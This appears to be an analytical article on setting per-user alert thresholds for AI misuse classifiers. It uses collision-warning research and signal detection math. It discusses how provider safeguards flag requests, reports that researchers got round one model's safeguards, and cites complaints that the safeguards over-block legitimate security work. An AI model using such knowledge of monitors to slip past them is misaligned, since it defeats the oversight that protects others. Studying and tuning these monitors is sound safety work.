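# Per-user alert thresholds for AI misuse classifiers: what driver warnings and alarm-fatigue research predict

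## Signal detection, alarms and misuse classifiers

A misuse classifier automatically scores requests to an AI model, the model's responses, or whole sessions for signs that a user is seeking prohibited help, such as a working attack on a computer network or a step towards a biological weapon. When a score passes a set level, the classifier raises a flag and the provider acts on it. Most users rarely trigger a flag, but a minority trigger them constantly, and many of those users have done nothing wrong and are flagged because their ordinary work resembles what the provider wants to stop.

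Computer security is the obvious example. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model whose classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model. The company said this affected under 5% of sessions. The day after the launch, the security firm CovertSwarm wrote in *Claude Fable 5* that a general office worker would barely notice this, but that for anyone running security work "that 5% is the job". Security experts, in a letter reported by CyberScoop, called the model's guardrails notoriously oversensitive and mentioned workers who could not get basic defensive tasks done. The signatories were defending a model that the US government had just restricted (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026), so they had a reason to stress how strict Anthropic's safeguards were. But the complaint continued after that dispute.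 In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent for easy security improvements to the engineer's own product. The engineer accepted a one-line fix, and then the safeguards halted the work, as they had before. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with the 5% figure, because an average over all sessions can stay low while one profession trips the classifier every day.

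Engineers who design collision warnings for cars face a similar problem, because drivers with quick reactions get many warnings they do not need. In *Tuning Collision Warning Algorithms to Individual Drivers*, Rakhshan, Pishro-Nik and colleagues (2014) calculated that fitting the warning threshold to the individual driver could cut false alarms by more than half. An AI provider could similarly set a misuse threshold for each user. A penetration tester, who is paid to attack clients' systems to find weak points, would then need a higher classifier score than an accountant to be flagged.

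### Scores, criteria and errors

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes how a detector, such as a person, a smoke alarm or a classifier, sorts cases into two kinds using one noisy measurement. By convention, the rare event the detector should find is called the signal, and everything else is called noise. Douer and Meyer (2019) give cyberattacks, malfunctions, pathologies and crimes as examples of signals in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*.

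When a classifier gives each session a score, harmless sessions cluster around a low value and harmful sessions around a higher one, and the scores in each cluster form a bell curve. The two curves overlap. For example, a student who asks how a known exploit works and an intruder who plans to use it may write nearly the same message and get nearly the same score, and no rule based on the score alone will sort both correctly.

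The criterion, or threshold, is the score above which the detector raises an alarm. A harmful session is a hit if it scores above the threshold and a miss if it scores below. A harmless session is a false alarm (called a false flag when the detector is a misuse classifier) if it scores above the threshold and a correct rejection if it scores below. Two proportions summarise the detector's performance. The hit rate is the share of harmful sessions that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that do.

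Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide and the score is worthless. For bell curves of equal width, Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the formula

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z of 50% is 0 and z of 84% is about 1.

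Suppose harmless sessions score 0 on average and harmful ones 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Sensitivity is then 2, and it stays at 2 wherever the provider puts the criterion. Two positions give these results:

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% |

With the criterion at 1, halfway between the curves, the classifier flags 159 of every 1,000 harmless sessions and misses 159 of every 1,000 harmful ones. Raising the criterion to 2 reduces the false flags to 23 per 1,000 but increases the misses to 500. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common misuse is and how much harm each kind of error does. Researchers often express the criterion as a ratio, β, which is the height of the harmful curve divided by the height of the harmless curve at the criterion. β is 1 when the criterion is 1 and about 7.4 when it is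 2, which means that a score of exactly 2 is about 7.4 times as likely for a harmful session as for a harmless one.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion varies. Both rows of the table lie on the same curve, and only a more sensitive detector has a higher one. With a sensitivity of 3, a criterion of 2 would still flag 2.3% of harmless sessions, but it would catch 84% of the harmful ones instead of half. A provider can therefore reduce false flags either by requiring a higher score and accepting more misses, or by building a classifier that separates the two groups better.

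### Misuse classifiers and what follows a flag

The classifiers are usually smaller AI models that run alongside the main one and check requests, replies or both. The consequences of a flag vary. The user may get a refusal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a softer consequence, in which the classifier blocks Fable 5 from answering, the user is notified, and the less capable Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. OpenAI may temporarily limit access to its strongest cybersecurity models during a review if activity crosses certain thresholds, and it acknowledges that legitimate security research will occasionally trigger these limits. The most severe outcome is that a reviewer (a person at the provider who examines flags) suspends the account. The effects of a false flag can therefore range from a slightly worse answer to the loss of a tool the user works with.

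Anthropic has disclosed that it sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign. It calls this band the safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, which in the example's terms moved the criterion to the left. Later in June 2026, after Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards, the company trained another classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that this also meant more flags on routine coding and debugging.

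Sensitivity can change too, but outsiders find that harder to see. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote its rules defining prohibited biology, used them to create new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology requests then fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often. The company attributes the drop to the classifier's finer distinction between benign and dual-use questions (those about work that could serve either medicine or weapons). Yet even a poor classifier could produce an 85% drop if the provider raised the criterion far enough. The hit rate is needed to tell the two explanations apart, but Anthropic reports that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, which is weaker evidence than a measured rate. The newest figures are open to the same doubt. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives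 with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, sensitivity rose, because raising the criterion alone would also have reduced hits.

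Developers and users may also disagree about what counts as an error. In its documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Fable's classifier is intended to block penetration testing, whoever asks for it, so on this definition a flag on an honest penetration tester is a correct detection. The tester has every reason to call it a false flag, since the work was legitimate. In signal detection terms, the company is trying to detect a type of task, while the tester thinks the classifier should detect a bad purpose. A per-user threshold makes sense only on the tester's view, because knowing who is asking can change how likely a bad purpose is but not what the task is. From here on, a false flag means a flag on legitimate use.

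### Collision warnings

A forward collision warning system monitors the gap between a car and the vehicle ahead and alerts the driver, with a light, a sound or both, when a crash threatens and there may be too little time left to brake. Rear-end crashes make up about 28% of all crashes in the figures that Rakhshan and colleagues cite. They count a warning as false when the driver would have reacted in time without it. Whether a warning is false therefore depends on the driver as well as the road, and a warning that a slow driver needs can be a nuisance to a quicker one at the same gap and speed. If the system uses a single threshold based on the reaction times of the whole population, false alarms are concentrated among the drivers who react fastest, much as a misuse classifier's false flags are concentrated among security workers.

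### Three meanings of a personal criterion

Fitting an alarm to "a person's response criterion" can mean fitting it to any of three quantities, which researchers who study drivers tend to conflate.

The device's threshold for a particular driver is the score, or the number of seconds to spare, at which its alarm goes off for that driver. The designer chooses this threshold, and the driver may not know what it is.

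People also differ in how readily they judge a situation dangerous. A cautious driver acts on a weaker impression of danger than a bold one. Meyer and Kuchar treat this personal threshold separately from the device's and work out how the two should interact. In their example, the person and the device each have a sensitivity of 1, noise averages −0.5 on the scale and signals +0.5, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. Without the device, the person should treat anything above −0.69 as a signal. That cutoff should drop to −1.32 if the device sounds, because the alarm is evidence of danger, and rise to 0.31 if the device stays silent. In the experiments they review, people shifted their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call "sluggish beta".

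Reaction time is how long a driver takes to notice a hazard and get a foot onto the brake. It isn't necessarily related to how dangerous the driver thinks the road is, so a nervous driver can still be slow to react.

Rakhshan and colleagues list vigilance, reaction speed and aggressive acceleration as ways in which drivers differ, but they calculate the device's threshold from reaction time alone, without using the driver's own judgement of danger. *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (2022) tested several warning algorithms on simulated aggressive, normal and conservative drivers, all with the same reaction delay of 1.3 seconds. One algorithm, at its early-alert setting, worked very well for the conservative drivers, with 87% of its warnings turning a crash into a near-crash, but none of the algorithms suited the aggressive drivers.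 These results show that driving style matters, yet the study concludes that designers must allow for differences between drivers, "especially the perception-reaction time", which it had held constant.

This confusion does limited harm in a car, where an earlier warning helps a slow driver and may well help a bold one too. It does more harm when someone applies the idea to AI models. The device's threshold corresponds exactly to the score at which the classifier flags this user. The person's own criterion could correspond either to a user's sense of what is acceptable to ask for or to a reviewer's readiness to conclude that a flagged account is engaged in misuse. Reaction time has no counterpart. The success of the driver research depends on reaction time because a car can measure it and it directly affects whether a warning is necessary. A provider would have to find a substitute for it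 in the user's past behaviour or verified status.

### Alarm fatigue

People who hear too many alarms start to respond late or not at all. This alarm fatigue results from both habituation and learned distrust. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, and it happens whether or not the person has formed an opinion about the alarm. Someone who lives beside a railway, for example, stops noticing the trains. Learned distrust, or the cry-wolf effect, is the belief that an alarm is probably wrong because it has been wrong before. Rakhshan and colleagues base much of their case for personal thresholds on this danger, warning that frustrated drivers may ignore the device or switch it off. However, they assume the effect without measuring it, and their results are calculations about reaction times.

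Distrust of an alarm, unlike habituation, can be correct. In Meyer and Kuchar's analysis, how far an alarm should shift a person's response depends only on how well it distinguishes signals from noise. Ignoring a poor alarm does almost no harm, and giving it too much weight can leave the person worse off than having no alarm. Ignoring a good one does serious harm. Habituation weakens the response to good and bad alarms alike. Reducing habituation requires fewer alarms, while reducing distrust requires a larger share of true ones. A higher criterion achieves both, which explains much of the appeal of personal thresholds, but it also produces more misses.

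With a misuse classifier, fatigue may lead reviewers to dismiss flags without checking them carefully, and users to stop taking the safeguards seriously or go elsewhere. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, says his users were looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards' interventions. This is weak evidence of fatigue, since Perla has some business interest in the claim, and leaving a product because it keeps interrupting is not quite the same thing.

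The case for per-user thresholds draws on driver warnings, a setting that favors them. The device measures the same person it warns and protects, and that driver gains nothing by misleading it. A misuse classifier measures users to protect other people, its flags may go to a reviewer the user never meets, and a few users would benefit considerably from a threshold that let more through. It is therefore unclear whether a method that suits drivers also suits users whom a provider is monitoring for misuse.

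## How a warning threshold is fitted to one driver

Rakhshan and colleagues describe a procedure for fitting warnings to each driver's reaction times. The car records how quickly its driver brakes, estimates the distribution of that driver's reaction times, and warns only when the time left before a crash is shorter than the driver may need.

### Measuring how fast one driver brakes

The measuring method comes from a companion paper by Rakhshan, Ray and Pishro-Nik (2014), *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers*. They assume that cars exchange positions and speeds by radio and receive the state of the traffic lights, so the system can time the driver's response in three situations. In the simplest, two cars have travelled at almost the same speed, within 250 feet of each other, for four seconds, and the car in front brakes. The system measures the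 time from when the gap begins to shrink until the driver behind slows down. It also times a driver who is closing in on a slower car when that car brakes, and a driver whose traffic light turns yellow. It ignores drivers who turn at the lights, since they were probably about to brake anyway.

The recorded times often overstate how long a driver needs to start braking, because people with plenty of room put it off. A driver eight seconds from a yellow light may wait three seconds before touching the pedal, even if they could have reached it in one. Some earlier researchers kept only the cases in which the driver was within four seconds of the light and had to decide at once, but a single driver provides few of those. Rakhshan, Ray and Pishro-Nik keep all the cases and fit a curve relating response time to time headway (how many seconds the car would take to reach the light or the car ahead).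 They then take the curve's value at a headway of 1.5 seconds, when the driver has no time to wait.

For a new driver the system has no data and uses the population's curve. Each recorded response then pulls the estimate towards the driver's own. With one type of event and a fixed headway, the model reduces to

estimated mean = population mean + w × (driver's average − population mean)

w = nB / (nB + V)

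where n is the number of recorded responses, B is the variance between drivers and V is the variance of one driver's responses. The weight w is 0 before the first response and approaches 1 as responses accumulate. (The model works with the logarithms of the times, because reaction times have a long right tail.) In simulation, five responses to the same kind of event gave a very good estimate of the driver's distribution, and fifty gave a nearly perfect one. So few are enough when drivers differ much more from each other than from their own average, which makes B large compared with V.

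Five responses are a less reliable guide to the threshold, which depends on how slow the driver's slowest responses are. The model assumes the same spread on the logarithmic scale for every driver, estimated beforehand from people in a driving simulator, so a few responses cannot show that one driver is unusually erratic. People also brake about 0.3 seconds faster in simulators than on the road. The authors suggest adding 0.3 seconds to the population mean to compensate, which they admit is ad hoc. They had not yet validated the model on repeated measurements from the same drivers.

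### The threshold at a 1% miss rate

Missing a real danger is worse than giving a false warning, so Rakhshan and colleagues set the miss rate at 1% and then calculate how many false warnings result. They choose a threshold T that the driver's reaction time exceeds only 1% of the time, and the system warns whenever the driver has less than T seconds left to react.

A system that knows nothing about its driver has to use the reaction times of the whole population. Among surprised drivers these follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve, with a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The average reaction time is then 1.31 seconds. On any bell curve, 99% of cases lie below the point 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so

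ln T = 0.17 + 2.326 × 0.44 = 1.19

T = e^1.19 ≈ 3.3 seconds

Both papers print the exponent as 1.9, which would give 6.7 seconds, but their final figure of 3.3 is right.

For a known driver, Rakhshan and colleagues assume an ordinary bell curve around that driver's mean, μ, with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds:

T = μ + 2.326 × 0.2 = μ + 0.465 seconds

A driver with average reactions would therefore get the warning with 1.78 seconds left instead of 3.3. Much of the common threshold is there to cover the slowest drivers, and a driver known to be quicker doesn't need that extra time.

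The personal margin is thin, though. If the system underestimates a driver's mean by 0.3 seconds, which is the gap between simulators and real roads, only 0.165 seconds of margin remain and the miss rate rises from 1% to about 20%. The bell curve is also doubtful, because the companion paper argues that one driver's times are skewed to the right, as the population's are. A skewed curve with the same mean and spread would raise the average driver's threshold slightly, to about 1.84 seconds.

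### How many warnings are false

Rakhshan and colleagues assume that, when a warning sounds, every amount of time left between zero and T is equally likely. They then average, over that range, the probability that the driver would have reacted in time anyway:

share of warnings that are false = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ P(reaction time < t) dt ≈ (T − μ)/T

The approximation holds because the driver nearly always reacts within T seconds. With the common threshold, it gives (3.3 − 1.31)/3.3, or about 60%, and the authors report "over 60%". With a personal threshold, they report 29.5%. They don't state that driver's mean, but the formula gives 29.5% for someone who averages about 1.1 seconds and 26% for the average driver. The companion paper reports a smaller reduction in false alarms, of more than 40%.

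The paper calls this quantity the false alarm rate, but it is the share of warnings that are false, because the model leaves out harmless situations in which no warning sounds. The difference matters because the number of false warnings falls further than their share. If all amounts of time left are equally likely, the common threshold gives the average driver unnecessary warnings over a range of about 2 seconds, and the personal threshold cuts that range to less than half a second. That removes roughly 77% of the false warnings and almost none of the true ones.

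These calculations are about imaginary drivers, and the results depend heavily on the assumption about time left. Ordinary traffic probably contains more two-second gaps than half-second ones, and if so, the share of false warnings would be higher under both thresholds. The model also leaves out how much a warning speeds up the driver's reaction, so it can estimate how many warnings a driver needed but not how many crashes those warnings prevented.

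Fitting the threshold to each driver still leaves a trade-off between misses and false warnings. Reducing the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% requires raising the average driver's personal threshold to 1.93 seconds, which increases the share of false warnings from 26% to 32%.

### Who bears the errors

The formula shows how unevenly a common threshold spreads the false warnings. These are the shares for four drivers whose reaction times all have a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds:

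| Driver's mean reaction time | Personal threshold | False warnings, common threshold | False warnings, personal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1.47 s | 70% | 32% |
| 1.5 s | 1.97 s | 55% | 24% |
| 2.0 s | 2.47 s | 39% | 19% |
| 2.5 s | 2.97 s | 24% | 16% |

The fastest drivers gain most. Rakhshan and colleagues think novices are among them and worry that novices will learn to ignore the device. But they also cite research suggesting that many novices fail to notice hazards and would benefit from good warnings.

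A common threshold also distributes misses unevenly, which the paper does not discuss. The 1% miss rate is an average over the population. A driver who averages 1 second almost never needs more than the threshold of 3.3 seconds, so the miss rate is close to zero, while a driver who averages 3.1 seconds needs more than that about one time in six. The gap grows quickly if the designer tolerates more misses. At an overall miss rate of 5%, the common threshold drops to 2.44 seconds, and a driver who averages 2.5 seconds gets no timely warning in about 60% of the cases that call for one. Slow drivers receive few false warnings at this setting, but only because the device warns them too late.

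In the paper's model, personal thresholds give every driver the same 1% miss rate. Slow drivers are safer than before. Fast drivers get far fewer false alarms, but their miss rate rises from almost zero to 1%. This is probably a good trade for fast drivers, who might otherwise switch the device off because of the interruptions. An AI provider that raised the threshold for security workers would be making the same kind of trade, except that the extra misses would put other people at risk.

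The gain also depends on how consistently the driver differs from the average. For a driver with a mean reaction time of 1.31 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4, the share of false warnings under a personal threshold is already about 42%. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the personal threshold reaches 3.2 seconds and is hardly different from the common one. Measurement errors have a similar effect. When the companion paper adds noise to the estimate of the driver's reaction times, the advantage over the common threshold shrinks towards zero.

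### A trial with drivers in a simulator

Jamson, Lai and Carsten (2008), in *Potential benefits of an adaptive forward collision warning system*, had already tried a similar idea on 45 people in a driving simulator. Their device sounded when the distance to the car ahead fell below

D = V × R + V²/2d − L²/2d

where V is the driver's speed, L is the speed of the car ahead, R is the driver's reaction time and d is the deceleration of both cars, set at 5 metres per second squared. The fixed version used 1.5 seconds for R. The adaptive version used the driver's own average from six braking events earlier in the session. This study therefore personalises by reaction time too, although it uses the mean and has no target miss rate.

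Each participant drove 35 kilometres three times, once without warnings, once with the fixed version and once with the adaptive version, and did not know which version was on. Near the end of each drive, a parked vehicle unexpectedly pulled out. Without warnings, drivers came within 1.11 seconds of the vehicle on average. The fixed version increased this margin to 1.66 seconds and the adaptive version to 1.45. Both improvements were statistically significant, but the difference between the two versions was not.

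Drivers accepted the adaptive version more readily. On a scale where zero meant right on time, they rated the fixed version 0.78 points too early and the adaptive version 0.23. Drivers with fast reactions preferred the adaptive version, while slow ones had almost no preference. High sensation seekers, who score high on a questionnaire about appetite for risk and novelty, also preferred it. Fast reactors and high sensation seekers found collision warnings more irritating in general, so the drivers most likely to turn a device off were the ones who benefited from having it adjusted to them.

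But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of personal warnings from that of later ones. The participants' measured reaction times averaged 0.97 seconds, partly because Jamson and colleagues started timing only when the driver's foot left the accelerator. At a steady 80 kilometres an hour, the fixed system would warn at 33 metres and the adaptive system at about 21 metres for the average participant. Most people in the trial therefore got later warnings from the adaptive system, and a fixed system set to 0.97 seconds might have pleased many of them equally well. Fast reactors' stronger preference for the adaptive system is better evidence for personal fitting, because a general liking for late warnings wouldn't explain it so easily.

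The simulated device also never misidentified a road sign as a car, as real radar can. Fitting the threshold to the driver would not prevent such errors.

### Fitting the warning to taste and driving style

A designer can instead base the threshold on when the driver wants a warning. One reference point could be the comfort boundary, the moment when the driver would normally brake without a warning. An alarm before that moment interrupts a driver who still feels in control, while a later one is more likely to be welcome because the driver should already have reacted. The distance a driver usually keeps from the car ahead also helps indicate preferred timing, and a car with forward radar can measure it continuously.

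Both quantities estimate the driver's own criterion, so unlike reaction time, they can reflect a preference for unsafe driving. A habitual tailgater may be comfortable following half a second behind the car ahead, and a device that learned this preference would give no warning when one was most needed. Any threshold based on preference therefore needs a limit below which the device warns regardless of the driver's habits.

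Puphal, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Warning Errors in Driver Support with Personalized Risk Maps*, infer the criterion from driving style. A risk map shows how dangerous each possible speed would be over the next few seconds. Their software calculates what a very defensive driver and a very confident one would do in the current situation, and then places the real driver between them:

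α = α_conf + (α_def − α_conf) × (a − a_conf)/(a_def − a_conf)

Here a is acceleration and α is the risk factor, set at 1 for the defensive driver and 0.04 for the confident one. Suppose the defensive driver would brake at 2 metres per second squared and the confident driver would accelerate at 1. A driver who brakes at 0.5 is halfway between them and gets a risk factor of 0.52, close to the 0.5 that the software assigns to a normal driver.

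The risk factor enlarges or shrinks the area around other vehicles that the software treats as dangerous, and it multiplies the resulting risk by 4 for a defensive driver and by 0.01 for a confident one. Since the alarm sounds at a fixed level of risk, multiplying by 0.01 has the same effect as raising the threshold a hundredfold. In the examples, defensive drivers got warnings they would not otherwise have received, and confident drivers avoided warnings they did not want. Normal drivers did not benefit because the standard setting already suited them.

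All these drivers were simulated, and the same planning software generated their behaviour and estimated their type, so it is not very surprising that it recognised them. The two studies also define a false warning differently. Rakhshan and colleagues count a warning as false if the driver would have braked in time, which depends on the driver's abilities. Puphal and colleagues count a warning to a confident driver in a medium-risk situation as false because such a driver would not like it. That warning can still be useful, because a confident driver can be wrong about the risk.

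The same group (Puphal, Flade and colleagues, 2024) ran over 200 further simulations for *Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, this time modelling drivers' mistakes in perception as well as their type. The simulated driver might overlook another vehicle, misjudge its speed or misread where it was going. When defensive drivers made such a mistake, the personalised system warned them an average of 1.55 seconds earlier than the standard one. For confident drivers, it avoided a false warning in 28% of the scenario variations, but when they made a mistake it warned them 0.24 seconds later on average and 7.75 seconds later in the worst case. The researchers chose the settings for confident drivers to reduce false warnings, so the 28% shows what those settings can do in simulation, not what drivers would experience.

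*BlinkBud* (2025) describes an earbud that warns its wearer about vehicles approaching from behind. With no individual data, its designers use a single threshold of about 3.3 seconds, which they describe as an average human reaction time. In the distribution that Rakhshan and colleagues use for drivers, only the slowest 1% take that long to react. The designers acknowledge that people differ in how much risk they tolerate and leave individual thresholds to future work.

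### Fitting the warning to attention

A driver who normally reacts in one second may take three while looking for a phone, so the need for a warning changes from moment to moment. LeBlanc, Eby and colleagues (2008), in *On-Road Evaluation of the SAVE-IT Vehicle Prototype*, tested a car with a camera that tracked which way the driver's head was turned. The standard collision warning assumed a reaction time of 2.6 seconds unless the driver was already braking. The adaptive version assumed 0.6 seconds for a driver facing forward and up to 3.6 seconds for one who had looked away for more than two seconds. It used the same values for every driver.

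Twenty-six people drove the car on a test track, and twelve of them also drove it on public roads. On public roads, the adaptive version cut forward collision alerts by 60%, from 6.0 to 2.4 per 100 miles, and lane-drift alerts by 88%. These reductions may be larger than a commercial system would achieve, because the researchers had set the standard collision warning to sound early so that participants would hear it. The counts also include both false and true alerts, and LeBlanc and colleagues expected some necessary warnings to arrive too late. For instance, a drowsy driver facing straight ahead would look attentive to the camera and could drift out of the lane without an alert.

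When the researchers asked directly, the drivers had no clear preference for the adaptive version, despite the large reduction in alerts. The US road safety agency NHTSA also reported, from a field test of ordinary collision warnings, that false alarms left drivers with mixed opinions, but that acceptance was not significantly related to how often the alerts sounded. Drivers may care more about which alerts disappear than how many. These results are a reason not to treat a falling alert count as proof of satisfaction.

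Head direction is a crude measure of what a driver has noticed. *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (Biswas, Gideon and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates what the driver believes about the car ahead. It assumes that a driver who looks away imagines that car continuing at the speed last seen. If the car was travelling at 25 metres per second and has since slowed to 20, the driver overestimates its speed by 5 metres per second. The system multiplies this error by 1.8 and adds the resulting 9 metres to the warning distance. This adjusts for a momentary mistake about the road without changing the values the system uses for the driver's usual reaction time and risk tolerance.

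Biswas and colleagues drew on a field study in which 37 people drove cars with ordinary collision warnings for four weeks. Observers who watched the recordings judged 1,873 of 2,033 alerts (92%) to be a nuisance or to involve no likely crash. That is well above the 60% that Rakhshan and colleagues calculated, but the observers judged how dangerous the scene looked, not whether the driver would have braked in time. The researchers tested the new method on only 60 of these episodes and conclude that it may reduce false positives and improve timing.

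### Adapting to the road instead of the driver

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 adjust their warnings without learning anything lasting about the driver. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) describes a threshold based on the average and variability of risk over a recent stretch of driving. A different driver in the same traffic would start from the same rule. If the threshold rises with average risk, as is usual in this type of statistical control, a long dangerous stretch could make the device slower to warn.

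*Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) describes a dashcam model that can warn, stay silent, or, when a scene is ambiguous, wait and look at the next frames more closely. On a test set of 1,219 videos, the area under its ROC curve was 0.689, against 0.610 for the best competing system (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This is a gain in sensitivity, but the model was still right in only about 19% of the one-second intervals in which it raised an alert, which leaves many false alarms for other methods to remove.

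*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) uses recordings of ordinary driving to report how well an alarm could predict that a driver was about to take control back from the car's driving assistance. A strict threshold caught 33% of the takeovers and raised false alarms in 2.3% of the uneventful periods. A looser threshold for the same alarm caught 57% but raised false alarms in 10%. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.6 for the strict threshold and 1.5 for the loose one, so the looser threshold caught more takeovers by raising alarms more readily, with no improvement in telling takeovers from uneventful periods.

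## What moving a threshold can and cannot achieve when misuse is rare

Suppose a misuse classifier with a 90% hit rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate screens 10 million sessions, of which 1,000 are misuse, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The classifier is very sensitive, with a d′ of about 4.4, compared with roughly 1.5 for the alarm that predicted drivers' takeovers. It catches 900 of the harmful sessions but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

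If p is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are true = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

When misuse is very rare, the share of flags that are true depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. A perfect hit rate would raise that share only from 8% to 9%. To make half of the flags true at a hit rate of 90%, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.009%, or about one in 11,000 harmless sessions.

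Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same argument about collision warnings in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms would signal a real one, even though engineers had built alarms with high hit rates and low false-alarm rates. Later recordings of ordinary driving support this. *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context* (2022) covers 2,034 warnings from more than 2,200 hours of driving, recorded in the field study that Biswas and colleagues also used. Analysts who watched the video judged a crash possible and imminent in nine cases, fewer than one in 200. Nine may be an undercount, since a single analyst rated most of the clips. The study also excluded drivers with a recent crash, who might have needed more of the warnings.

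A designer can increase the share of alarms that are true by defining the target more broadly. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested warning of possible collisions, which are much more common than actual ones. Anthropic's classifier for Fable targets penetration testing by anyone, which has a similar effect on the share but does not help honest testers.

### The best threshold for a given base rate

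The provider has to decide what to do with a session that has a particular score. Flagging it risks a false flag, and letting it through risks a miss. Flagging has the lower expected cost when

P(misuse | score) × cost of a miss > P(harmless | score) × cost of a false flag

By Bayes' theorem, the odds of misuse given the score are the odds before anyone saw the score, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of the two curves' heights at that score. The provider should therefore flag when

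likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss)

Meyer and Kuchar give the same rule, measuring each cost relative to that of the correct decision. The right-hand side is the best value of β and also the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point. When the event is rarer, that point moves to a steeper part of the curve, near the bottom left, where both hits and false alarms are few.

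For two bell curves of equal width, with harmless sessions averaging 0, the rule becomes

criterion = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′

Take a classifier with a sensitivity of 3 and a provider that considers a miss 1,000 times as costly as a false flag. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, β is about 10 and its logarithm is 2.30, so the criterion is 1.5 + 0.77 = 2.27. Other base rates give quite different answers:

| Base rate | β | Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are true |
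|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 99% | 23% | 4.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% | 0.65% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 3.04 | 49% | 0.12% | 0.40% |

When misuse is rarest, this provider does best by letting about half of it through. Catching more would produce so many false flags that their combined harm would outweigh the harm prevented, even if each false flag did only a thousandth as much harm as a missed case of misuse.

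Nearly all the flags in the table are false, although every threshold in it is optimal. A low share of true flags therefore doesn't prove that a provider has set its threshold badly. The provider may have decided that misuse is so harmful that catching one case is worth raising 150 flags. That decision is easier to defend when a flag leads to a slightly worse answer than when it leads to a suspended account. If wrongly suspending a user is 100 times as bad as wrongly giving them a weaker model, a miss is only 10 times as bad as a false suspension, and the optimal threshold for suspension at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 rises to 3.80. At that threshold, the classifier catches 21% of misuse and wrongly flags about 7 in 100,000 harmless sessions. A provider can reasonably apply several thresholds to the same score, one for each consequence.

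Raising the threshold further soon makes the classifier miss most misuse. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold would have to be about 4.25 for half of the flags to be true, and the classifier would then catch only 11% of misuse. To catch 90% with the same share of true flags, the provider would need a classifier with a sensitivity of about 5.

The formula requires the base rate of misuse and the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm, and nobody knows either number well. With a sensitivity of 3, a tenfold error in either moves the criterion by 0.77, the distance between the last two rows of the table. When misuse is rare, the two numbers have almost the same effect on the criterion, so a provider that overestimates the harm tenfold and underestimates the base rate tenfold will still set about the right threshold.

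### Personal thresholds as a single cutoff on probability

In every row of the table, a session that scores exactly at the criterion has a 1 in 1,001 probability of being misuse, even though the three criteria differ. The provider could make the same decisions by calculating each session's probability of misuse and flagging every session above that cutoff. The cutoff depends only on how bad a missed case of misuse is relative to a false alarm.

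The same holds if each row is a different user. A higher score threshold for a trusted user and a lower one for a stranger amount to a single threshold on the probability of misuse, if that probability reflects what the provider knows about each person. So personalising a threshold means using information about the person. Without such information, the provider has no reason to treat one user's score of 2.5 differently from another's, as long as the same kind of error would do equal harm in both cases.

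Information about users' base rates can reduce both missed misuse and false flags. Suppose the provider can tell that 9 million of the 10 million sessions come from users whose base rate is 1 in 100,000. Those sessions contain 90 cases of misuse, and the remaining million contain 910. The common threshold of 2.27 catches 768 cases and raises about 117,000 false flags. With a threshold of 3.04 for the safer group and 1.53 for the other, the same classifier catches 889 cases and raises about 74,000 false flags. No common threshold could achieve that, because moving it always trades one error for the other. However, the share of harmless sessions flagged falls from 1.2% to 0.12% in the safer group but rises to 6.3% in the riskier one, which raises a question of fairness.

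Personal thresholds set without information about the users perform worse than a common threshold. If the provider randomly assigned half its users a criterion of 0.73 and the other half a criterion of 3.04, it would catch 74% of misuse with a false-alarm rate of 12%. A common criterion of 1.19 would catch 96% with the same false-alarm rate.

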